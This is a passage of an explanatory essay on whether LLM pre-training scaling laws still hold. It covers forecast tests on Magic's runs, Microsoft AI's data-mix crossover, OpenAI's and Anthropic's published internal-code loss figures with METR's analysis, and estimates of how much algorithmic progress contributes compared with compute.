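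Other researchers test their formulas on runs that already exist. *Skaling* (2026) fits several formulas to the lower-compute runs from an earlier study, Farseer, and uses them to predict the 112 runs that used the most compute. Chinchilla's formula was off by about 2.3% on average. Its error was largest, at 3.5%, for models trained near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, where one might expect it to do well. A new formula that combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data was off by only 0.6%. Some apparent failures of scaling may therefore be failures of one formula. However, because these runs existed before the new formula, this is weaker evidence than a forecast registered before the runs.

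A simple power law, fitted separately for each ratio of tokens to parameters, had a slightly lower error than the new formula near the best ratio (0.77% versus 0.88%). But these separate fits don't help choose the ratio, because each covers only one.

Developers can also forecast a large run from its own early results. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* suggests saving money by training the target model on about 30% of its data and extrapolating. This is a sensible way to plan a budget, but because the forecast comes from the large run itself, it doesn't test whether results from small models predict those of large ones.

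### A test with Magic's four runs

Magic used the same recipe to train four models, labelled e21 to e24 after the approximate power of ten of their training compute. It published their losses in bits per byte but drew its curve through all four, so the curve is not a forecast of any of them. Readers can make a forecast by fitting a curve to the first three runs and predicting the loss of the fourth. The forecasts below assume that each run used ten times the compute of the previous one.

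| Held-out text | e21 | e22 | e23 | e24, forecast | e24, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.383 |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | no valid curve | 0.587 |

The loss on private code fell by 0.024 at the first step in compute and by 0.020 at the second, five-sixths as much. Under a power law with a floor, each fall is the same fraction of the one before when compute grows by the same factor at each step. The third fall should therefore have been 0.0167, giving a loss of 0.185. The measured fall was 0.008, about half the forecast. The loss on research papers also fell by about half as much as predicted.

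The forecast's apparent failure depends on the compute figures, and the labels e21 to e24 are not exact counts. Magic matched the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about half of GPT-3's compute, or roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Judging by the losses, this was probably the e23 run. If the first two runs used exactly 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, the second step was fifteenfold, and the forecast for code rises to 0.190, which removes more than half of the error. Magic calls the last step tenfold, but the two runs cost about $0.5 million and $4 million, which suggests that it was closer to eightfold. With an eightfold last step and tenfold earlier ones, the forecast is 0.187.

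Even with exact compute figures, the fit would be fragile. A curve with three constants passes exactly through three points, which leaves no data for estimating the error. Because of rounding, each published loss could be off by 0.0005, which is enough for the forecast for code to range from 0.182 to 0.188 and the floor from −0.02 to 0.14, even though a negative floor is impossible. Fitting the last three runs instead of the first three raises the floor from 0.10 to 0.19. Three models are too few for a fit, and MIT EECS recommends five as a starting point.

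The loss on mathematics solutions is another reason for caution. It fell slightly more at the second step than at the first, which cannot happen under a power law with a floor if the steps in compute are equal. Uneven steps would help to explain this, as would a setting that suited the third model better than the others.

On all three kinds of text, the last run did improve less than the first three suggest. The three results come from the same four models, so they are not independent confirmations. The scaling law may bend, but uneven steps or a poorly tuned fourth run could also explain the smaller improvement. Magic has extended its curve beyond e24, so its next run could properly test the law if the recipe stays the same.

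### When small runs favour the wrong recipe

Developers often need to know only which of two recipes will be better at full scale, not the exact loss of a large model. Microsoft AI describes a case in which the recipe that won in small runs did not win in large ones, contrary to what many developers assume.

For an earlier generation of models, the team prepared two mixes of training text. One was about half code, and the other contained much more science, engineering and mathematics. In small runs, the science-heavy mix gave a lower loss on held-out science and engineering text, as the team had intended. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix for about 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP per model, and changed nothing else. The science-heavy mix gave a lower loss on science text at first, but partway through training the code-heavy mix's loss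 fell below it and was still lower at the end.

The team suspects two sources with good scientific content but little variety and many near-duplicates. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. Small models could learn a lot from them, but larger models may soon have run out of new things to learn. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from inspecting the losses on individual sources, and the team doesn't report a run without the two sources.

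The result shows that one comparison at a small scale is not enough to choose a mix, but it does not refute scaling laws for loss. Each mix can follow its own power law, and two such curves will cross if the one that starts lower has a smaller exponent or a higher floor. Microsoft AI now compares how mixes improve across several model sizes. When it chose the mix for its newer model, it retrained the best candidates with about 2.8 times the compute and found that the winner no longer changed. That is reassuring, though the increase is much smaller than Marin's 300-fold extrapolation. Magic had similar trouble with recipes, finding that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

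This makes it hard to interpret a single figure for a recipe's efficiency. Kimi's model card for K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, gives an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over its predecessor, K2, meaning the new recipe should need about 40% of the compute to do as well. The figure compares two recipes and doesn't forecast K3's loss, so it can't be used to test a scaling law. If the two recipes' scaling curves have different slopes, the advantage will change with scale.

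### Which forecasts become public

Companies choose which forecasts to publish. A company that made ten forecasts and published the best two would look accurate even if the other eight had failed. A failed forecast can also go unreported without any dishonesty. If a large run goes badly, engineers look for a bug, change the recipe and restart, and the original forecast no longer applies to the model they release. Registering forecasts in advance solves these problems only if the team does so for every large run and reports the runs it abandons.

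The tests that outsiders can check are also small. Marin's two runs used about 10^23 FLOP each, around 1/200 of the estimate for GPT-4. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Microsoft pre-trained its next base model in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. On the rough assumption that each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, the run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 500 times as much as either of Marin's.

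Each test also covers only one recipe. Delphi's law applies to a standard network that uses all its parameters for every token, trained on mostly English web text with some code and mathematics. Its constants would not carry over to the mixture of experts that Microsoft trained mostly on code. Marin made a separate forecast when it switched to a mixture of experts. A developer with a new recipe can copy Marin's method, but has to train a new series of small models and fit the constants again.

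## What the leading labs' loss figures show

Until November 2026, outsiders who wanted to know whether loss was still falling in the leading labs' largest models had to rely on press reports and on remarks by people with a stake in the answer.

### The reports of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers did not find it reliably better at tasks such as coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X that there was no wall.

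Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and helped commit it to scaling, made the doubts harder to dismiss. He had left earlier that year to start his own company, and in November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that pre-training as we know it would end, because compute keeps growing while the supply of text does not. This second claim is about data, and a scaling law can hold exactly even if developers run out of the text they need to keep scaling.

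OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times its price for GPT-4o. The model scored far below o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics. Many users found it only slightly better than GPT-4o and took this as confirmation of the earlier reports. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5*, OpenAI's team gave priority to the model's loss on held-out internal code, because public benchmarks had leaked into training text and become unreliable.

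In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited better pre-training and later training for the model's improvement. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen and that there were no walls in sight. Google published no loss figures to support this, so his statement was the same kind of evidence as the reports it contradicted.

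### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published 13 losses on internal code, starting with GPT-3.5's. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports the approximate values he gave for some of them: 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models, including about 0.76 for an unnamed one. Anthropic quoted figures for four more of the models in its reply two weeks later, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) includes those figures.

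| Model | Release | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| Unnamed model | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

The last column restates the loss as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens. The changes look small, but Pachocki associates the model at 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which.

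*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019. OpenAI was already using loss on internal code when GPT-4.5 disappointed people, so it probably did not choose the measure afterwards to make its results look better. But it did choose when to publish the record, and did so only after the loss had begun to fall steeply. The purpose of Pachocki, its chief scientist, was to propose that developers agree on limits, set partly by loss, and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

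Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years in most of the models OpenAI released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out how small the gap is between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

The table gives two reasons to doubt that the flat part is the wall people had reported. First, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that OpenAI built the two reasoning models on GPT-4o's base model or a close relative. If so, the chart shows one pre-training run several times, and the three points are no more evidence about scaling than one would be. Second, by February 2025 OpenAI had GPT-4.5, a base model with a clearly lower loss, but it later released o3 and then GPT-5.2 with losses close to GPT-4's, so those models were not the best predictors it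 could train. A very large base model is expensive to run, and the company was getting big gains from reinforcement learning on smaller ones.

### How sharp the change in 2026 was

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, analysed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold acceleration, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, by fitting two straight lines to loss against release date, with the point where the lines meet also fitted to the data. The lines met in February 2026. Cotra and Denain left out an unreleased internal model that appears on OpenAI's chart.

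The size of the speedup depends heavily on the baseline, because the slope before 2026 is an average over very different periods. From GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by only about 0.004 a year, which makes the later rate dozens of times faster. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, it fell by about 0.05 a year, which makes the later rate only three times faster. METR's updated post puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The later trend line covers less than a year, so although its direction is clear, a few more models could change its slope considerably.

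Two broad measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own MCI, have no matching break in early 2026. If a lower loss makes a model more capable, one would expect some sign of it in these measures.

Three METR researchers offered an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that a model's score depends on both its base model's loss and how well it uses additional output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers. Better use of output tokens can raise scores while loss stays almost constant, as happened when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. If OpenAI's progress later shifted from reasoning to pre-training, an index that reflects both could rise smoothly even though the trend in loss had changed.

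METR's explanation fits the order of events, but so does the possibility that the 2026 models became much better at predicting OpenAI's code and only a little better at everything else. Testing successive models on varied tasks, with a small, fixed limit on output tokens, could distinguish the two. If METR is right, the scores should jump in 2026.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve, in a paper by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study that gave the exponent of 0.05. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He has reservations about using it as a limit, mainly because it doesn't capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds.

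The two companies' loss figures cannot be compared directly. Each company measures loss on its own code with its own tools, so a lower figure does not mean its model is better. Only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage notes, and only roughly, because a given improvement in a model may lower the loss more on repetitive code than on unusual code.

According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That earlier decline is useful evidence against the wall, because Anthropic's loss should have flattened too if pre-training had stopped responding to scale throughout the industry after GPT-4. It is not decisive, because Anthropic may have started further behind. A company whose models are smaller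 than its rival's can keep improving for years by catching up, and we could then learn little from its loss about what happens at the largest scale.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgraded version (often called 3.6), and 3.7 Sonnet came out over eight months and also had nearly the same loss, though each was more capable than the one before. As with GPT-4o and o3, a chart of loss by release date shows a plateau whether or not anyone had tried to train a better base model.

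### Why a chart by date cannot test the law

Neither company has published the compute behind its points, so a flat stretch could mean either that extra compute had stopped lowering the loss or that the company had not used more. The dates are also imprecise. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, and a reasoning model may come out a year or more after its base model.

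The same points plotted against training FLOP would separate the main explanations.

| What happened | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI kept compute steady, then raised it | Bunched together at similar compute and loss | Further along the same curve |
| Extra compute stopped helping until OpenAI changed its recipe | Spread over a wide range of compute at almost the same loss | Below the old curve |
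| OpenAI kept compute steady, then improved its recipe | Bunched together at similar compute and loss | Below the old curve, with little extra compute |

Only the middle row would be evidence that the law had broken, and then only for the older recipe.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 allow a rough version of this test, because GPT-4.5 is estimated to have used about ten times as much compute. Loss fell by nearly 4%, from 0.91 to 0.876. Kaplan's original curve predicts an 11% fall for a tenfold increase in compute, while the refitted Chinchilla formula, which assumes loss has a floor, predicts about 1.5% at GPT-4's scale. GPT-4.5 therefore improved much less than the older curve predicts but did not clearly fall short of the newer one. However, neither curve describes loss on OpenAI's code, and GPT-4.5 surely differed from GPT-4 in more than compute.

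A third data point would help to show whether returns were shrinking, but the result depends heavily on the missing compute figures. If OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with the same compute as GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, then loss fell by about 4.5% for each tenfold increase in compute on the way to GPT-4 and by nearly 4% on the way to GPT-4.5, which is close to a steady trend. If GPT-3.5 used ten times as much, the first figure becomes almost 10%, and the return on compute fell by more than half from the first step to the second. Both assumptions fit the same three losses, so people who believe scaling has hit a wall and people who don't could each choose the one that suits them.

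The fall in 2026 is easier to interpret because it is so large. Going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76 at a rate of 4% per tenfold increase would take roughly 5,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, or about 10^30 FLOP. That is some 20,000 times the estimate for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 run, and far more than anyone's hardware could supply. With Kaplan's steeper exponent of 0.05, about 17 times GPT-4.5's compute would be enough, which is far more plausible. But GPT-4.5's own improvement fell well short of that exponent, which is evidence against using it unless something went wrong in GPT-4.5's training. Better data or algorithms therefore probably account for much of the fall.

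If so, the 2026 models are good news for pre-training but provide little evidence about the old scaling law. To let others test the new recipe's own curve, OpenAI would have to publish the losses of the small models it trained with that recipe and the forecast it made before the large run. It made such a forecast for GPT-4, also on internal code, so it may well have the records.

Even a chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis would also need to show each model's parameters and training tokens, because a small model deliberately trained on more text than is compute-optimal would lie above the curve without contradicting the law.

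### Could the measurement itself be misleading?

One objection, which Mowshowitz mentions, is that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. OpenAI used cl100k, which has about 100,000 different tokens, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k, which has about 200,000, for GPT-4o. Vocabulary size affects the loss per token, as O'Shei (2026) notes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*.

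If the losses were not corrected for the switch to o200k, the chart would understate the improvement during 2023 and 2024. A larger vocabulary tends to contain longer tokens, so the same code takes fewer tokens and each is harder to predict. If o200k split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of more than 5%, larger than the chart shows.

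A change in tokens could account for the 2026 fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 only if OpenAI had adopted shorter tokens, splitting the same code into 18% more of them. That would make every model slower and more expensive to run, so it is unlikely to explain the whole fall. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the figures in bits per byte.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, but this has less effect on comparisons between models because all of them are tested on the same text. Unusually difficult code in the sample would raise all the losses together and leave the differences much the same. Small differences, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, are still too uncertain to interpret. A small sample could exaggerate a gap of 0.14, for instance if a few repetitive files make up much of the text, but it is very unlikely to produce a gap that large where no real difference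 exists.

Toby Ord raised the more serious problem that recent models train on more code than older ones, so they may have become better at predicting code in particular. The chart would then overstate the improvement in pre-training as a whole. He has also suggested that the chart's shape could be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

Ivanov examined the question about code using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their base models' loss on three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous text, all dating from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses for differences in tokens. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well, and his estimate of progress at equal loss hardly changed when he switched between kinds of text. He concludes that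 the focus on code doesn't matter much.

His result weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it. The losses on individual datasets agreed less closely than the averages of three, and OpenAI's chart uses a single dataset from a single company. Losses on code and web text could also correlate strongly even if models were improving faster on code than on everything else, as long as the same models led on both. None of the 19 models came from OpenAI. OpenAI could address these gaps by publishing losses on several other kinds of text for the same 13 models.

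The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test code is also unknown, as Aubard notes. If it is 0.6, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the same fall removed less than a quarter. A minimum of 0.6 would leave the next few models much less room to improve on this test.

### Two years of progress arriving at once

People who accept the figures mainly disagree about what the steep part of the curve means. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer gw (2026) argues that it largely reflects a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. It then solved its training problems and used the accumulated improvements and chips together.

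The timing supports this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, which is almost exactly when METR's two lines meet. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months. By outside estimates, a very large training run takes three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again after Spud. gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this, but considers it the best explanation so far and thinks METR should have included it.

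From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year. This is less than the 0.05 a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress over the whole period has not been unusually fast, but it has been notably uneven from one released model to the next.

Anthropic's curve is a partial check on the backlog explanation. A company that never stalled would have no backlog to release, so its loss curve should bend less in 2026, and METR does find a weaker bend for Anthropic. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have started falling faster too. Something both companies share, such as more chips or AI systems that help with research, may also have contributed.

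The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If the backlog accounts for most of the steep fall, progress should soon return to roughly its long-run average. At 0.04 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in the second half of 2028. At METR's faster rate, it would reach 0.69 by about May 2027. Pachocki thinks another avalanche of pre-training advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, so he does not assume that the backlog is used up.

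## Separating scale from better data and algorithms

A new model can beat its predecessor because its developer used more compute or a better recipe. The recipe covers the network design, the training algorithm, the settings, the data and everything else about training except its scale. Only the gain from compute is evidence about the scaling law.

Two experiments can separate the effect of scale from that of better data and algorithms. A developer can keep the training recipe (the data and algorithms) fixed and vary the compute, which traces one scaling curve. Or the developer can train a model with each of two recipes using the same compute, which measures the distance between their curves at that level of compute. Comparing this year's released model with last year's can't separate the two effects, because both the recipe and the compute have usually changed.

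Researchers express the advantage of a better recipe as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the old recipe would need to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new one needs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how a company could calculate this for its own models. In his invented example, the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a newer recipe in 2026. According to the 2025 recipe's scaling curve, the old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new recipe is therefore worth a factor of about 3.3, and the extra compute a factor of 3.

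This method relies on a scaling law to measure the new recipe. The company never trained the 2025 recipe with 10^26 FLOP, so it has to extrapolate the old curve to ten times the compute of the largest run. If the old curve flattens before that point, the company will underrate its new recipe.

### Shifted curves and steeper curves

A better recipe can lower the whole loss curve or make it steeper. In the invented example below, the old recipe's avoidable loss (the part above the floor) falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.15. Recipe A needs a third of the old recipe's compute to reach the same loss at every scale. Recipe B is no better than the old recipe at the smallest scale, but its exponent is 0.18.

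| Compute (relative) | Avoidable loss, old recipe | Avoidable loss, recipe A | Avoidable loss, recipe B | Efficiency gain, A | Efficiency gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 3 | 16 |

On logarithmic axes, A's line is parallel to the old recipe's, while B's diverges from it. A team that tested both recipes with up to 100 units of compute would choose A, although B overtakes it at about 240 units.

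Recipe B's efficiency gain grows from 2.5 to 16 even though the recipe stays the same, so a single figure, such as Magic's claim of more than tenfold, is hard to interpret.

### Data compared with model design

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran the fixed-compute experiment on public research from 2019 to 2025. They took one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and differ in network design, training algorithm and settings. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that its makers filtered with a trained classifier.

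At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. The gains seem to be largely independent, since separate, additive effects for the data and the model explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of a newer dataset without changing the model.

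The models had trained on different kinds of text, so Patel and Han compared their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, instead of their losses. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses, though repeated runs with different random seeds reduced the noise. The benchmarks may also favour the newer data, because UltraFineWeb's classifier predicts which text will improve a model's performance. Part of the gain could therefore come from choosing text that suits this sort of test.

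The small scale of the runs matters more, since the largest used about a two-millionth of the estimated compute of GPT-4. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Patel and Han also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible. Some design changes keep training stable and others save memory, but neither benefit shows up much in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

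Small scale also biases the comparison in the opposite direction, by hiding the newer datasets' advantage in size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was big enough. A much larger run would have had to repeat it many times, giving the newer datasets an advantage in size as well as quality. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is good evidence that data mattered a great deal for small models, but it doesn't show how much data contributed to the performance of a leading lab's model.

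### What cleaner text does to the fitted curve

Patel and Han measured how much better data helps at a given scale. To find out whether it also changes the slope, researchers have to fit a separate scaling law to each dataset. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, did this with 23 datasets made from the same web crawl. They filtered 14, for instance by removing offensive pages or near-duplicates, and had a language model rewrite some or all of the text in the other nine. They trained over 2,000 models with the same network design and 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured loss on the same held-out texts.

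They then fitted Chinchilla's formula to each dataset. Both the coefficients (A and B) and the exponents (α and β) changed, often in ways that partly cancelled out.

- **Filtering.** In one set of fits, removing offensive pages raised α, the exponent for model size, from 0.26 to 0.44, but lowered β, the exponent for data, from 0.23 to 0.18. With 100 times the compute, the best model would then be only 4 times as large instead of 9 times.
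- **Deduplication.** Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text, and the team credits this with a 100-fold gain in compute efficiency. Removing near-duplicates as well gave a larger gain.
- **Rewriting.** Turning web pages into questions and answers raised α from 0.38 to 0.47 and lowered β from 0.32 to 0.29. Mixtures of rewritten and original text did better than either alone, and the best proportion changed with scale.

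The curves for different datasets often crossed, as they did for Microsoft AI's two mixes, so the best dataset for a small model was often not the best for a large one.

The individual numbers are much less reliable. The 100-fold gain comes from projected curves on a chart spanning 10^21 to 10^35 FLOP, but the largest training runs on filtered text used at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The gain also conflicts with the team's other figures, which put the most aggressive deduplication at 10 times better than exact deduplication and 300 times better than none. Those figures imply that exact deduplication is 30 times better than none, not 100.

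The fits share some problems with Kaplan's. Every model used the same peak learning rate and a batch of a million tokens, so a run on 100 million tokens had only about 100 updates. The coefficients also rose and fell with their exponents. The team sees this as a real trade-off, but the fitting may have produced part of the pattern, as it did for B and β in the refit of Chinchilla's data.

Ardalani and colleagues examined this instability in an appendix. Fitting the standard formula to 299 pairs of training and test text gave an irreducible loss, E, below 0.1 in 59% of cases, which is implausible for real text. Adding a penalty that pulled E towards a more realistic value cut that share to about 3%, and the differences between datasets remained. Data quality therefore probably does change the slope, though the size of the change is uncertain.

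Rewriting also makes compute harder to count. The team rewrote the text with an existing 7-billion-parameter model, which had itself taken compute to train. If a developer counts only the new model's compute, the older model's contribution looks like an improvement in the training recipe. The effect can be large. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of its training compute.

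### Estimates of yearly progress

Controlled experiments at the scale of a leading model would cost most outsiders too much, so they usually estimate progress from models that companies have already released. Anson Ho and colleagues produced the best-known early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula for loss to 230 models, with a term for the year each appeared. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly three times a year. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000 times.

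Later estimates mostly use benchmark scores and vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability and applies two methods to it. One is to fit a statistical model of capability, compute and time, and the other is to find later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Aaron Scher used a version of the second method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, fitting lines through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

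| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of loss | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of capability | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Lines through the cheapest models | 60× | not stated here |
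| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Ho's judgement of the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho's guess of a 10-fold gain per year, given with an 80% interval, covers later training such as RL as well as pre-training. He calls the evidence shoddy, and his reasons are convincing. Companies rarely disclose training compute, so each trend is based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounding that fivefold gain monthly gives 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year, but this treats a difference between two companies' training recipes as progress over time.

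The statistical models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 model assumed that every lab had an equally good recipe at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Developers also train for popular benchmarks, which would inflate any estimate based on scores.

Even the low end of these ranges is well above zero, and results from quite different methods support this. We can be fairly confident that recipes improve by a factor of several a year, but we don't know whether that factor is 3 or 20. With that much uncertainty, no one can subtract the recipe's contribution from a released model's improvement and treat the rest as a test of the scaling law.

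### Gains that grow with scale

Ho himself doubts that new inventions could account for an efficiency gain of 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their recipes would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, yet the networks are broadly similar. Better data may explain some of the difference. A few old inventions may also have become more valuable as developers used more compute, as recipe B did in the example.

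In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new components. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Most of the later changes to the transformer gave less than a twofold gain each, and the gains overlapped. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain at a small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

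Switching from the LSTM to the transformer changed the slope of the curve. The avoidable loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. A transformer with its main improvements since 2017 removed had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements mostly shifted the curve.

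The team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and added an estimate from other studies for mixtures of experts. The total efficiency gain since the LSTM was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes whose value depends on scale. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla's correction of Kaplan's advice on model size contributed a factor of 3.7, and it matters more at larger budgets because Kaplan's error grows with compute.

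The total of 3,360 comes from a very long extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM curve stops about five orders of magnitude short of the budget in question. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from an earlier version of the study, about twice the current one. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs at scale far less than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The measured growth from 7.9 to 29 is reasonable evidence that the gain depends on scale, but the 3,360 is closer to an illustration.

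If the finding is right, the contributions of scale and recipe cannot be fully separated. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer adopted a mixture of experts once, changed nothing else and kept adding compute, the model's efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it would stay at twofold. Much of the "algorithmic progress" in a long historical estimate could therefore come from applying more compute to a few old inventions.

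Davidson also suggests calculating what would happen if his hypothetical company trained the 2026 recipe with only the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the new recipe is worth 2.5 times as much compute at the old scale and 3.3 times as much at the new one. The difference shows how much of the gain depends on the extra compute. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, during which compute grows too little to distort the result much. If so, their internal figures may be better than any outside estimate, but he has no company data to confirm this.

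### Compute and recipes at the leading labs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute in the largest runs grows about 5 times a year and that better algorithms increase efficiency 2 to 6 times a year. On those figures, the two have contributed similar amounts. But if some of the efficiency gain depends on scale, it would shrink as soon as compute stopped growing, so a forecast that assumes constant compute can't also assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate.

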